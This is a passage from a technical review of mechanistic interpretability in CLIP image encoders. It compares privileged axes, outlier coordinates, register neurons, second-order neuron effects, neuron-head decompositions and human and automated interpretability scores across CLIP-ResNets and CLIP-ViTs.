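Another explanation starts from the task. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) ask when two networks that solve the same task must have matching axes. Suppose that at two successive layers, a linear map (plus a constant shift) turns one network's activations before the nonlinearity into the other's. If the task's inputs push a neuron in the first network to both sides of zero and the next layer reads its output, the ReLU puts a kink in the network's response where that neuron crosses zero. The linear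 map can't remove this kink, so the second network must have a kink in the same place, and therefore a matching neuron, up to scale.

If every solution to the task uses at least $m$ of a layer's $d$ neurons, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the neurons must match. For example, if $m$ were 2,000 and $d$ were 3,072, at least 65% would have to match. A harder task raises $m$ and leaves less freedom in the choice of axes. Yamins and Nayebi prove that agreement at the last layer forces agreement in earlier layers under further assumptions, chiefly that no neurons are redundant. They haven't measured $m$ for real networks, and they leave redundancy for future work. Their main proofs cover ReLU and a smooth variant of it, and they expect similar results for GELU.

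The argument depends on an elementwise nonlinearity, and Yamins and Nayebi conclude that it applies to a transformer's MLP neurons but not to its residual stream. They use this to reinterpret a negative result by Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who had looked for privileged axes in vision transformers. In their view, residual coordinates are the wrong place to test for such axes.

Srivastava and colleagues also start from the nonlinearity. They hypothesize that it breaks the rotational symmetry, and that some axes then serve the task better than others. They trained small convolutional networks to match or avoid a reference network's axes, so their results aren't evidence about a stream without a nonlinearity.

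By this reasoning, we should expect special axes in the stream of a CLIP-ResNet, where a ReLU follows every addition, and among the MLP neurons of a CLIP-ViT. Only the Adam explanation predicts special axes among a CLIP-ViT's residual coordinates. The two explanations are compatible, because the first doesn't rule out special axes there, even though it doesn't predict them.

Adam may not explain everything special about residual coordinates. In the language models that de Varda and colleagues studied, native axes matched slightly better between models than rotated axes did. Caples and Neuhaus measured only kurtosis, so we don't know whether training with SGD would also remove this small advantage.

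### Outliers in CLIP's final image vectors

CLIP encoders of both designs can have outlier coordinates. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) measured the kurtosis of the final image vectors in 16 CLIP encoders that keep much of their accuracy on unusual versions of ImageNet, such as sketches. They compared these with networks of the same designs that lack this robustness. Many of the robust encoders, including some ResNets, had a kurtosis far above 3. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures had values of about 3. Fine-tuning a robust encoder on ImageNet lowered its kurtosis.

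These outliers lie in the shared embedding, and neither architecture makes that embedding's axes privileged. A CLIP-ResNet can therefore have neurons that are privileged because of its ReLUs and, one layer later, output coordinates that are special only because of training.

Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large and varied training data produce the outliers. They cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found very large activations in transformers trained on such data but not in those trained on ImageNet. This is compatible with the Adam explanation, because Caples and Neuhaus varied the optimiser on the same data, whereas Crabbé and colleagues compared models that differed in their data or training objective. Outliers may well require both a suitable optimiser and suitable data.

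To find out whether extreme directions affect classification, Crabbé and colleagues analysed the matrix $W$ that turns an image vector into a score for each ImageNet class. They split $W$ into perpendicular directions (its singular vectors) and measured each direction's importance by multiplying its share of the strength of $W$ by its average absolute cosine similarity with the image vectors. In every robust CLIP model, one direction was far more important than average by this measure. For OpenAI's ViTs, the labelled concepts that this direction separated best were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". For OpenAI's ResNet-50, they included "knitted" and "chequered".

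Crabbé and colleagues call these "privileged directions", but they are generally mixtures of several coordinates, so we can't infer from the texture labels what any outlier coordinate stands for. The CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet also had privileged directions, even though they had no outlier coordinates.

### The neurons behind high-norm patches

In a ViT, the extreme values are concentrated in certain patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports patches with unusually long vectors in three families of ViT, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Training the models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, removed these outliers.

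An outlier patch is a whole vector, while an outlier coordinate is one position within the vectors. They often occur together, since one huge coordinate can make a vector long. A vector with 768 coordinates of size 1 has a length of about 28, and changing one of them to 100 raises the length to about 104. But a vector can also be long without any coordinate being unusually large compared with the others.

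Studies define outlier patches differently, too. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) counts patches whose vectors are longer than 60 in CLIP's ViT-B/16, or longer than 100 in the larger ViT-L/14. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% in each model. Every model has outliers by that rule, even if all its vectors are about equally long, so showing that the selected patches are unusual requires a further comparison.

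In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the MLP of layer 6. Across 1,000 images, the vectors first appeared after that MLP. Fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at the patches with long vectors, and these neurons' activation maps matched the positions of those patches almost perfectly. The patches tended to lie in uniform background areas.

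The researchers then selected ten neurons whose activations best marked the outliers and called them register neurons. In each one, they copied the highest activation to a chosen patch and set the activation everywhere else to zero. The long vector appeared at that patch, which also drew the class token's attention. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

With the outliers moved out of the image into an extra token that started as a vector of zeros, the encoder still classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly without training on those classes. Silencing the register neurons instead lowered accuracy by about 20%. This means the encoder depends on the long vectors, but not on where in the image they appear.

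Sun and colleagues found that very large activations in ViTs act as constant biases in attention, which may be their purpose. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no patch has anything useful to contribute. If the head puts most of its weight on outlier patches, and these give nearly the same values for every image, its output is nearly constant. Robinson and colleagues found almost identical background vectors in a CLIP-trained ViT, which fits this idea.

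The outlier patches aren't entirely constant, however. Jiang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to a single token's vector from DINOv2, a ViT trained without captions. It reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet with an outlier patch and 73.3% with a patch from the centre of the image. Outlier patches therefore carry information about the whole image, perhaps as smaller variations added to a large constant component.

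Image patches that carry the outliers also seem to lose their own content. Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on photographs with a misleading word written over the object, and the model chose the written label 50.5% of the time. Moving the outliers onto the word reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the word with a plain patch.

The register neurons explain where the large vectors come from, and Adam could explain why such a vector lies along a few coordinates instead of being spread over all of them. If so, an encoder trained with SGD might still have outlier patches but no outlier coordinates, though nobody has yet shown this for CLIP.

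### Extreme and important, but not a concept

Register neurons activate far more strongly at outlier patches than most neurons do, and silencing them as a group damages classification. Yet they don't represent visual concepts the way a spider neuron does. Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that "not all neurons have a feature-related role".

A register neuron is active roughly where the image shows plain background, but those patches are just a convenient location for the activity, which doesn't serve to mark them as background. If later layers used the activity to identify background patches, moving it to a token outside the image should disrupt their processing, but accuracy didn't fall when it was moved.

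The same caution applies to outlier coordinates in the residual stream. If ablating a coordinate lowers accuracy, the network depends on that coordinate, but ablating a constant bias would also lower accuracy. To connect the coordinate with lighthouses, we would need to show that changing it affects the score for "lighthouse" much more than the scores for unrelated words. Goh and colleagues did part of this for emotion neurons when they raised one neuron's activation and checked the score for a particular word.

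Kurtosis can also miss a coordinate that represents a concept. Suppose one coordinate of ViT-B/32 reached 20 only at patches showing a lighthouse, and these made up one patch in 10,000. If all the other values followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, kurtosis would be about 90 at those patches and 3 everywhere else, for an average of about 3.01. A coordinate with the value 20 at every patch would give an average of about 90, even though it would carry no information about the picture.

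## What does a single neuron contribute to the output of each encoder?

We can see from a neuron's activations when it responds, but not how its response changes the final image vector. Goh and colleagues tested this effect for some emotion neurons by raising one activation at a time and comparing scores. Two later methods measure it for all the neurons in a layer, one in CLIP-ViTs and the other in CLIP-ResNets. Both decompose the image vector, or part of it, into a sum in which each neuron has its own terms. Because images and texts share a space, we can then compare a neuron's terms with words.

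Both methods are evaluated mainly by classification accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP compares an image with one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and predicts the class with the most similar caption. If replacing some terms of the sum hardly changes accuracy, those terms carried little information that this task needs. They may still have had an effect, even a harmful one. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that switching off a single attention head in a CLIP-ViT could improve its results on an image-text search task by up to 1.2%.

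### Direct and indirect effects in a CLIP-ViT

Leaving layer normalisation aside, the output of a CLIP-ViT is easy to split, because the residual stream is a plain sum. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects the class token's final vector into the shared space, $p_0$ a neuron's activation at the class token, and $w$ the column of the MLP's output matrix that this activation multiplies. The neuron's direct effect on the output is

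$$p_0\,P w.$$

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured the direct effects of all the MLPs together by mean-ablation, which replaces a contribution with its average over many images and so removes whatever was specific to the image. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%, and in two larger models it fell by less than two points. Almost all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

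The neurons can still be important. Suppose a neuron responds to lighthouses and is active at the patch that shows one. The MLP adds the neuron's output to that patch's vector, but only the class token's vector reaches the projection. The information has to reach the class token through a later attention layer, and the direct effect doesn't include that route.

We could instead replace the neuron's activation with its average, run the rest of the encoder and see how the output changes. This change is the indirect effect, and it includes every route from the neuron to the output. But several neurons often carry similar information, and later layers can compensate for a missing part. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described such self-repair in language models. If the output barely changes, we can't tell whether the neuron contributed little or other parts of the encoder compensated for its loss.

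### The second-order effect

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measure a route between these two extremes. They follow a neuron's output through one later attention layer to the class token, and from there straight to the projection. For a neuron in layer $l$ and an image $I$, we can write their formula as

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\;\sum_{h}\;\Big(\sum_{i} a_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i(I)\Big)\;P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w.$$

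The outer sums run over the later attention layers $l'$ and the heads $h$ in each. In the brackets, $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the class token's attention weight on that position in that head. The bracketed term is therefore a single number, which is large when the neuron is active at the positions the head attends to.

Everything after the brackets is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the image. $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, so it is the transformation the head applies to a vector when moving it from one position to another. Multiplying it by $w$ and then by $P$ gives the direction in which this neuron pushes the image vector through this head.

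Suppose the lighthouse neuron has an activation of 5 at one patch and 0 everywhere else. A head that gives the patch a weight of 0.2 contributes its fixed vector with a strength of $0.2 \cdot 5 = 1$. Another head that gives the patch no weight contributes nothing, however active the neuron is.

This formula does not depend on the heads' internal coordinates, which the architecture leaves arbitrary, because the value and output matrices appear only as a product. It also does not depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream, so the method describes a CLIP-ViT in terms of its MLP neurons without relying on any residual coordinate.

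Layer normalisation complicates the formula slightly. For a given image, it only scales and shifts a vector. Gandelsman and colleagues include the scaling in the formula and divide the shift equally among the neurons that could have contributed to it. The shift is mostly constant, so it makes little difference in experiments that subtract an average.

The formula leaves out any path that passes through two attention layers or a later MLP. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although a neuron can change them by altering the queries and keys of later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues leave this effect, and interactions between neurons, for future work.

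### What happens without these effects

Most of their experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, whose twelve layers are numbered from 0 to 11. They mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time, using means from about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. These come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, which fits the idea that late heads collect information from the neurons. Neurons in layer 11 can't have second-order effects, since no attention layer follows them. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

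For layer 9 of ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two kinds of ablation:

| Effect removed from all neurons in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Without any ablation, this encoder classifies a little over 60% of the images correctly. Removing one route, as in the second-order test, does more damage than removing the neurons' information from every route, as in the indirect test, because of when the removal happens. In the indirect test, the later layers receive the altered stream, so their response can compensate for the removal. In the second-order test, they run on the original stream, and the researchers change only the terms that the neurons contribute to the final sum, so the later layers cannot compensate.

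Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. The test ablated all of layer 9 at once, so other neurons in that layer can't have compensated, and any repair must have come from information in other layers. The second-order effect may also include something that later layers normally cancel out, in which case removing only one side of the cancellation would also do damage.

The 52.3% figure is therefore closer than the 29.6% figure to what would happen if we switched off layer 9. The lower figure measures how much these neurons normally contribute to the image vector through this one route, which makes it more useful for describing what a neuron does when the encoder is working as usual.

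### One direction, on few images

For each neuron, the researchers found the line in the shared space along which its effect varies most from image to image. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance that this line captures, which averages 48.2% for the second-order effect but only 11.0% for the indirect effect. An indirect change passes through all the later nonlinearities and can end up pointing in almost any direction.

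For comparison, *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) measured the outputs of whole attention heads in several large vision transformers, including CLIP models. In late layers, the first direction explained only about 10% of the variance in a head's output. A single neuron's second-order effect is therefore much closer to lying along one direction than a late head's output is, though the measurements come from different models.

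A neuron in layer 9 acts through the 24 heads of layers 10 and 11, so its effect could vary along up to 24 directions, apart from small complications due to normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether one is enough. They replaced each neuron's effect with

$$\phi(I) \approx x(I)\,r + b,$$

where $r$ is the neuron's main direction, $x(I)$ is a number that depends on the image, and $b$ is the average effect. Doing this for all the neurons in a layer hardly changed the accuracy. Over half of the variance lies outside the main direction, but evidently not much of it matters for sorting images into ImageNet classes. It could still matter for something else, such as telling apart two photographs of the same class.

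The effects are also sparse, as a neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of the images. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers mean-ablated every neuron's effect on all images except those where it was large, but fell significantly when they ablated it only on the 100 images where it was largest. Because the test covers a whole layer at once, it could have missed a few neurons that matter on many images.

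If each neuron has a large effect on 2% of images, a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 61 with a large effect on a typical image. Neurons this sparse can still represent several unrelated things. The ImageNet validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so 2% of its images equals 20 full classes. A neuron that matters only for yachts, convertibles and one breed of dog would be well under 2%.

### Describing a neuron in words

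Once a neuron has a direction $r$ in the shared space, we can try to build that direction out of text vectors:

$$r \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j).$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's vector for the text $t_j$, and $\gamma_j$ is its weight, which may be negative. The method first picks the text that best matches $r$ from a large pool. It then repeatedly picks the text that best matches what remains of $r$, refitting the weights each time, and stops after a set number of texts. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions generated by a language model.

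The clearest example is neuron 2914 in layer 9, which Gandelsman and colleagues conclude is polysemantic. Its top four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", all with positive weights. Its top descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand, and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The images with the largest second-order effects showed both cars and boats.

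That is probably right, but yachts, convertibles, limousines and pinstriped suits are all arguably related to money. On that reading, the neuron resembles the topic neurons that Goh and colleagues found in RN50x4, which respond to a cluster of related things. However, the dog's neck doesn't fit, and the researchers note that further concepts appear when the top 50 images are included instead of just the top ten. Some of their other examples look more coherent, such as neuron 4, which has "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", all related to winter.

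The word list alone is weak evidence in either case. The researchers needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the original accuracy, so the top four leave out much of the direction. The method would also return 128 texts for a random vector, many of them unrelated to each other. A mixed list can mean that the neuron responds to several concepts or that no text in the pool describes it well. The images are better evidence because they don't depend on the pool.

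A further experiment tested the lists by using them to fool the encoder. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP classifies as deer, for example, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best separate "deer" from "dog", and collected the words that contributed most to that separation. A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes that combined a dog with these words but didn't mention deer, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

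If the neurons respond to unrelated things as well as to deer, those things should push the image vector towards "deer". On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from 100 random neurons and 3.3 when they were chosen for their similarity to the difference between "deer" and "dog". The method did less well on four other pairs of classes, fooling CLIP with 5.3 to 8.0 pictures out of 100, but it beat the alternatives each time. This is good evidence that the word lists contain information about what the encoder confuses, but the test used groups of 100 neurons, so it doesn't show that any particular neuron is polysemantic.

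### Splitting a ResNet neuron by attention head

The same approach can't reach most of a CLIP-ResNet, because of the ReLU after every residual addition. Bu and Gandelsman therefore start after the last ReLU, where only the attention pooling remains. For a given set of attention weights, pooling is a weighted sum, so the image vector is

$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\;\sum_{h}\;\Big(\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\;W_{VO}^{n,h}.$$

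The sums run over the neurons $n$ of the last layer and the heads $h$ of the pooling layer. The value $z_{i,n}(I)$ is neuron $n$'s activation at grid position $i$, plus a learned number that marks the position. Position $i = 0$ is the average over the grid, which replaces the class token. The vector $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is neuron $n$'s row of head $h$'s combined matrix, and it is fixed in the shared space.

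The ResNet formula has nearly the same form as the ViT's second-order formula, with an attention-weighted activation in brackets followed by a fixed vector. But it covers the whole output (apart from constant biases), whereas the ViT formula covers only one kind of route from one layer. Bu and Gandelsman also keep the heads separate instead of adding them up, so their basic unit is a neuron-head pair. They mostly used RN50x16, which has 3,072 neurons in its last layer and 48 pooling heads, or about 147,000 pairs.

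They then repeated the test with a single direction. They estimated the main direction of each neuron or pair from a set of 1,000 images, replaced all the contributions with their approximations along these directions, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They also tried several directions per neuron and a larger encoder, RN50x64:

| Directions kept | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| All (original encoder) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
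| One per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four per neuron | 70.0% | – |
| One per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The last row follows from the formula, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. For one neuron and one head, the brackets contain a single number, and the vector they multiply is the same for every image. The pair's contribution therefore always lies along one line, so replacing it with its main direction loses nothing.

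The rows for whole neurons are the informative ones. Suppose a neuron acts through only two heads, with fixed vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the heads' attention-weighted activations are 2 and 2 on one image and 4 and 4 on another, the neuron contributes $(2, 2)$ and then $(4, 4)$, which point in the same direction. If the first head's activation is 4 on a third image, but the second head attends to a part where the neuron is inactive, the neuron contributes $(4, 0)$. We then need a second direction to describe the neuron's contributions across the three images.

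Using only one direction for each ResNet neuron lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, so a neuron's 48 heads don't always rise and fall together. With four directions, accuracy is within 0.7 points of the original, so the heads don't act independently either.

### Important pairs are spread over many neurons

Bu and Gandelsman also ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions and mean-ablated the lower-ranked ones. Keeping only the top 20% reduced accuracy by about 5%. The same pairs tended to be important across the whole dataset, so one fixed selection worked for all images.

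The top 10% of neuron-head pairs did better than the top 10% of neurons by nearly 38 percentage points. The two selections are the same size, since a tenth of the neurons is about 307, and with 48 heads each they make up about 14,700 pairs, a tenth of all the pairs. We would expect pairs to do better because they can be chosen individually, while choosing a neuron means taking all 48 of its pairs. But the size of the gap suggests that the important pairs belong to many different neurons, and that a typical neuron matters much more through some heads than through others.

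### The butterfly neuron

The butterfly neuron of RN50x16, number 624, is the main example of what the split can add. Its word list begins with "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Head 21 narrows this to butterflies on clothing, a concept that appears only when we look at the neuron and the head together. The head's own top words are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no obvious connection to butterflies or clothes.

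The pair's word list doesn't mention clothing, however. It starts with "butterfly", followed by "roses" with a negative weight and "grizzlies" with a positive one. The pair's direction is also much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The fixed vector in the formula determines what the pair adds to the image vector, which here is roughly "butterfly". The attention-weighted activation determines when the pair adds it, and for this head the sum is largest when the butterfly is on a piece of clothing. A text description of the vector can't capture this condition because it doesn't take the attention weights into account.

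In another case, the split better describes what the neuron responds to. Neuron 2384 and its pair with head 35 both have images of routers among their top examples. The neuron's top words are "kobe", "alfa" (negative) and "redmond", but the pair's top word is "routers", with a large weight. This may be because the neuron's main direction blends several heads and so isn't close to any one word. The labels don't always improve, though. Neuron 1300 and its pair with head 46 respond to people, but the pair's top words are "cnn", "cto" and "varsity", the last two with negative weights.

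To find other narrow concepts like the one for butterflies, Bu and Gandelsman randomly selected six neurons from a pool of thirty whose directions closely matched some English word, and used a language model to help pick out promising pairs. Each of the six had several pairs with concepts narrower than the neuron's own. Because the pool favoured neurons that are easy to describe, we don't know how common such pairs are among the other 3,000 or so neurons.

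The pairs can also help identify properties of new images. In a dataset of car photographs, Bu and Gandelsman tracked the five pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible". Their shares of the output correlated with the presence of these properties at 0.85 and 0.71, respectively.

### Why the pairs are not clean units either

Some pairs respond to unrelated things, just as neurons do. For both the butterfly-clothing pair and the router pair, at least one of the ten images with the largest contributions doesn't belong. Bu and Gandelsman list this as a limitation of their method.

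They also measured how widely the top ten images of each neuron and each pair are scattered in CLIP's embedding space. A tight cluster suggests a single subject. Far more pairs than neurons had tight clusters, but there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this would happen even if the proportion of tight clusters were the same in both groups. To show that pairs are cleaner on average, one would have to compare proportions.

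A segmentation test suggests that concepts are also spread over many pairs. The task was to mark which pixels belong to each class, using the pairs whose directions best matched the class name. The average IoU score rose from 20.0% with the best 100 pairs to 26.2% with the best 20,000. If a few pairs had contained all the encoder's information about a class, adding thousands of worse matches shouldn't have helped.

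A privileged basis doesn't make the neuron the smallest meaningful part of a CLIP-ResNet's computation. The last ReLU acts on each neuron's activation separately, which determines what the pooling layer receives but not how that layer uses the activations. One neuron can affect the output in 48 different ways, each with its own direction and its own pattern of attention. The neuron is still a natural place to look for what the encoder has detected, but a single label may be too coarse to describe how that detection affects the image vector.

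Splitting into smaller parts has no obvious stopping point. We could split every pair again by grid position, which would multiply the number of parts without making them any easier to name. Bu and Gandelsman say that the right minimal component is still an open question.

Neither study reports a comparison with random axes, so neither tests whether the neurons' axes are special. If we randomly rotated the 3,072 channels after the last ReLU and adjusted the pooling matrices to match, every new coordinate would still be a single number at each position, and every head would still multiply it by a fixed vector. One direction per pair would therefore preserve the accuracy of 70.7% for random axes too. The other results might well change. If random axes needed more directions each, or if the top 20% of their pairs preserved less accuracy, that would be evidence that training had organised the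 output around the neurons. The same test would work for the hidden layer of a ViT's MLP.

### Why the numbers don't rank the architectures

Using one direction per neuron was almost enough in ViT-B/32 but lowered RN50x16's performance by 3.8 points. The two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude from this that the transformer has simpler neurons than the convolutional network.

The ResNet neurons are in the last layer before the pooling, and everything in the image vector passes through them. The ViT neurons are in the middle of the last few layers, and their output reaches the class token by several routes, but the method follows only one. On that route, a neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 also acts through only 24 heads, compared with 48 for a neuron in RN50x16, so there are fewer ways for its contribution to need a second direction.

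The studies also replaced different shares of the output, which matters even more. Bu and Gandelsman replaced the contributions of all the neurons in the last layer, which together make up the whole image vector. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced only the second-order effects of one layer in the ViT. Suppose that keeping one direction introduces an error of 10% into every neuron's contribution, and that these errors add up in the same way in both encoders. The total error is then 10% if the replaced terms make up the whole image vector, but 2% if they make up a fifth of it. An error of 2% may not change accuracy noticeably, so equally simple neurons would look simpler in the ViT.

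Model size also changes the result within one architecture. Using one direction per neuron lost 2.9 points in RN50x64 and 3.8 points in the smaller RN50x16. Comparing a large ResNet with a small ViT would therefore mix the effect of size with any effect of architecture.

The ViT ablation figures have no counterpart for the CLIP-ResNets. The 29.6% for layer 9 of ViT-B/32 comes from removing everything image-specific in one kind of route. Doing the same to the last layer of a CLIP-ResNet would remove everything image-specific from the output. Accuracy would then fall to chance because of the layer's position, regardless of what its individual neurons contribute.

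The segmentation scores aren't comparable either. Gandelsman and colleagues report an average IoU of 59.0% for neurons in ViT-B/32, more than twice the 26.2% for RN50x16. But the ViT only had to separate one object from its background, whereas the ResNet had to tell many classes apart in the same picture.

A fair comparison would apply the same split to both encoders. The ViT formula also gives each neuron-head pair a fixed vector, up to normalisation, so one could count how many directions are needed to describe a neuron's effect relative to the number of heads it acts through. The two encoders should have similar accuracy, and the replaced terms should account for a similar share of the image vector. Both methods would still treat the attention weights as given, which could hide important neurons in either design. In RN50x16, Bu and Gandelsman found fewer than 18 neurons that work somewhat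 like register neurons: silencing one changes how much attention the last grid position receives. Such a neuron can change the contributions of all the others, and neither formula includes that effect in the neuron's own contribution.

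## Can people make sense of neurons in one encoder more easily than in the other?

Goh and colleagues considered most of the neurons they sampled interpretable, but they relied on their own judgement and examined no CLIP-ViT. A 2023 study made a fairer comparison by giving people outside the research team the same task for units from both designs and counting the correct answers. A 2024 follow-up replaced the people with a program. Both studies included a CLIP-ResNet and a CLIP-ViT.

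### Guessing which image activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image networks to see whether units become easier to understand as networks and datasets grow. The nine included a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B, both trained on 400 million samples.

Each trial tests one unit. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine from the opposite end of its range. Two more images appear in the middle, one from each end, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Participants don't have to name what the unit responds to. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

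For each network, the researchers chose 84 units by drawing a layer at random and then a unit from it, so wide layers didn't dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. Altogether, more than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The ViTs and ConvNeXt scored lower than GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), the oldest network in the study.

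The researchers considered a gap of 10 percentage points large enough to matter in practice and chose their sample size accordingly. In their pilot study, scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across units. With 84 units per network, the standard error of the difference between two networks is about $0.15\sqrt{2/84} \approx 0.023$, so the study could easily miss a true gap of three or four points. The CLIP-ResNet and the CLIP-ViT are unlikely to differ by much, but a small difference is quite possible.

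In both CLIP encoders, people understood units in later layers much better than units in earlier ones. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend, so CLIP's large training set may make late units clearer and early ones more obscure, whatever the architecture. Because of the trend in CLIP, a score averaged over all layers probably understates how well people understand units in the last layers, where Goh and colleagues found their multimodal neurons.

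In the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between a unit's score and how concentrated its activation was within the image. This result does not support the idea that convolutional units are easier to understand because each responds to a limited region. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those with more compressible activation maps tended to be more interpretable. The trend was significant for only one of three measures ($p = 0.021$), and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing all three.

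### Which units of the ViT did people judge?

In the convolutional networks, the units came from convolution layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of residual blocks. Many of these units come before a ReLU, so they are not strictly neurons, but they lie on the same privileged channel axes as the neurons.

For the ViTs, Zimmermann and colleagues say that they used only the "position-wise feedforward layers", which are the MLPs. That still leaves two sets of units in each block of a ViT-B, the 3,072 in the hidden layer and the 768 outputs that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They cite earlier visualisation work that mostly used the hidden layer after its GELU, which suggests that they did the same. However, the 2024 follow-up says that it keeps to the 2023 selection and describes this as "the linear layers in each attention head". The two descriptions don't agree, and the possible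 sites would answer different questions:

| Possible site in a ViT-B | Units | What a score there would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of the MLP, after GELU | 3,072 | Neurons |
| Hidden layer of the MLP, before GELU | 3,072 | The same axes as the neurons, but with a different lower end |
| Output of the MLP | 768 | Additions to residual coordinates, whose axes the architecture leaves arbitrary |
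| Linear layers of attention | 768 per matrix | Queries, keys, values or additions to the stream, all on arbitrary axes |

The lower end matters because half of the reference images come from it. Before the GELU, the least activating image is the one with the most negative value. The GELU maps strongly negative values close to zero, and its lowest outputs come from inputs near −0.75. The nine images on the "weak" side could therefore be quite different before and after the GELU, even for the same hidden unit.

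The units probably came from the MLPs' hidden layers, though the published descriptions don't confirm this. If they did, a score of about 80% means people can make sense of a ViT's MLP neurons roughly as well as a ResNet's channels. If the units were MLP outputs, the result would be more surprising, because those axes are arbitrary.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Paying people to judge every unit of a network is too expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between an image $q$ and a set of reference images $E$. If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating images in the middle, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two reference sets, the program's estimated chance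 of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\big(s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big) - \big(s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\alpha$ is a single number fitted to 5% of the units that people had judged. The chance is high when each middle image looks more like its own set than like the other. Averaging over 20 trials gives the Machine Interpretability Score.

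For individual units, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human scores allows. The researchers also had the program pick the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the "easy" units and worst on the "hard" ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The program's score is therefore a good substitute for this human task.

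They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Among the nine networks from the human study, the CLIP ResNet-50 appears to rank second by average score, after GoogLeNet, and the CLIP ViT-B/32 last. The average scores of all 835 networks lie between about 0.80 and 0.91, so the gap between the two CLIP encoders is at most about 0.11.

This is the most direct evidence that a CLIP-ViT's units are harder to interpret than a CLIP-ResNet's, but architecture may not be the cause. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, so a difference in accuracy could explain part of the gap. It is also still unclear which kinds of ViT units were scored. If many were queries, keys or MLP outputs, we would expect a lower score from the symmetry argument, and we would learn little from it about the MLP neurons.

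Layer type doesn't explain the gap in any simple way. Across all the networks, linear layers scored slightly higher than convolutions, and convolutions scored higher than normalisation layers. A selection of only linear layers should therefore have raised the ViT's score, if anything.

A low average score can also come from a mix of readable and unreadable neurons. In the networks whose units varied most, scores formed two groups, one typical of other networks and one only slightly above chance. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the near-chance group could explain most of the differences in average score between networks. If so, the CLIP-ViT might have many neurons as clear as the ResNet's, but a larger share that nobody can make sense of. Testing this would require comparing the full score distributions of the two CLIP encoders, site by site.

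### What do visualisations of ViT units look like?

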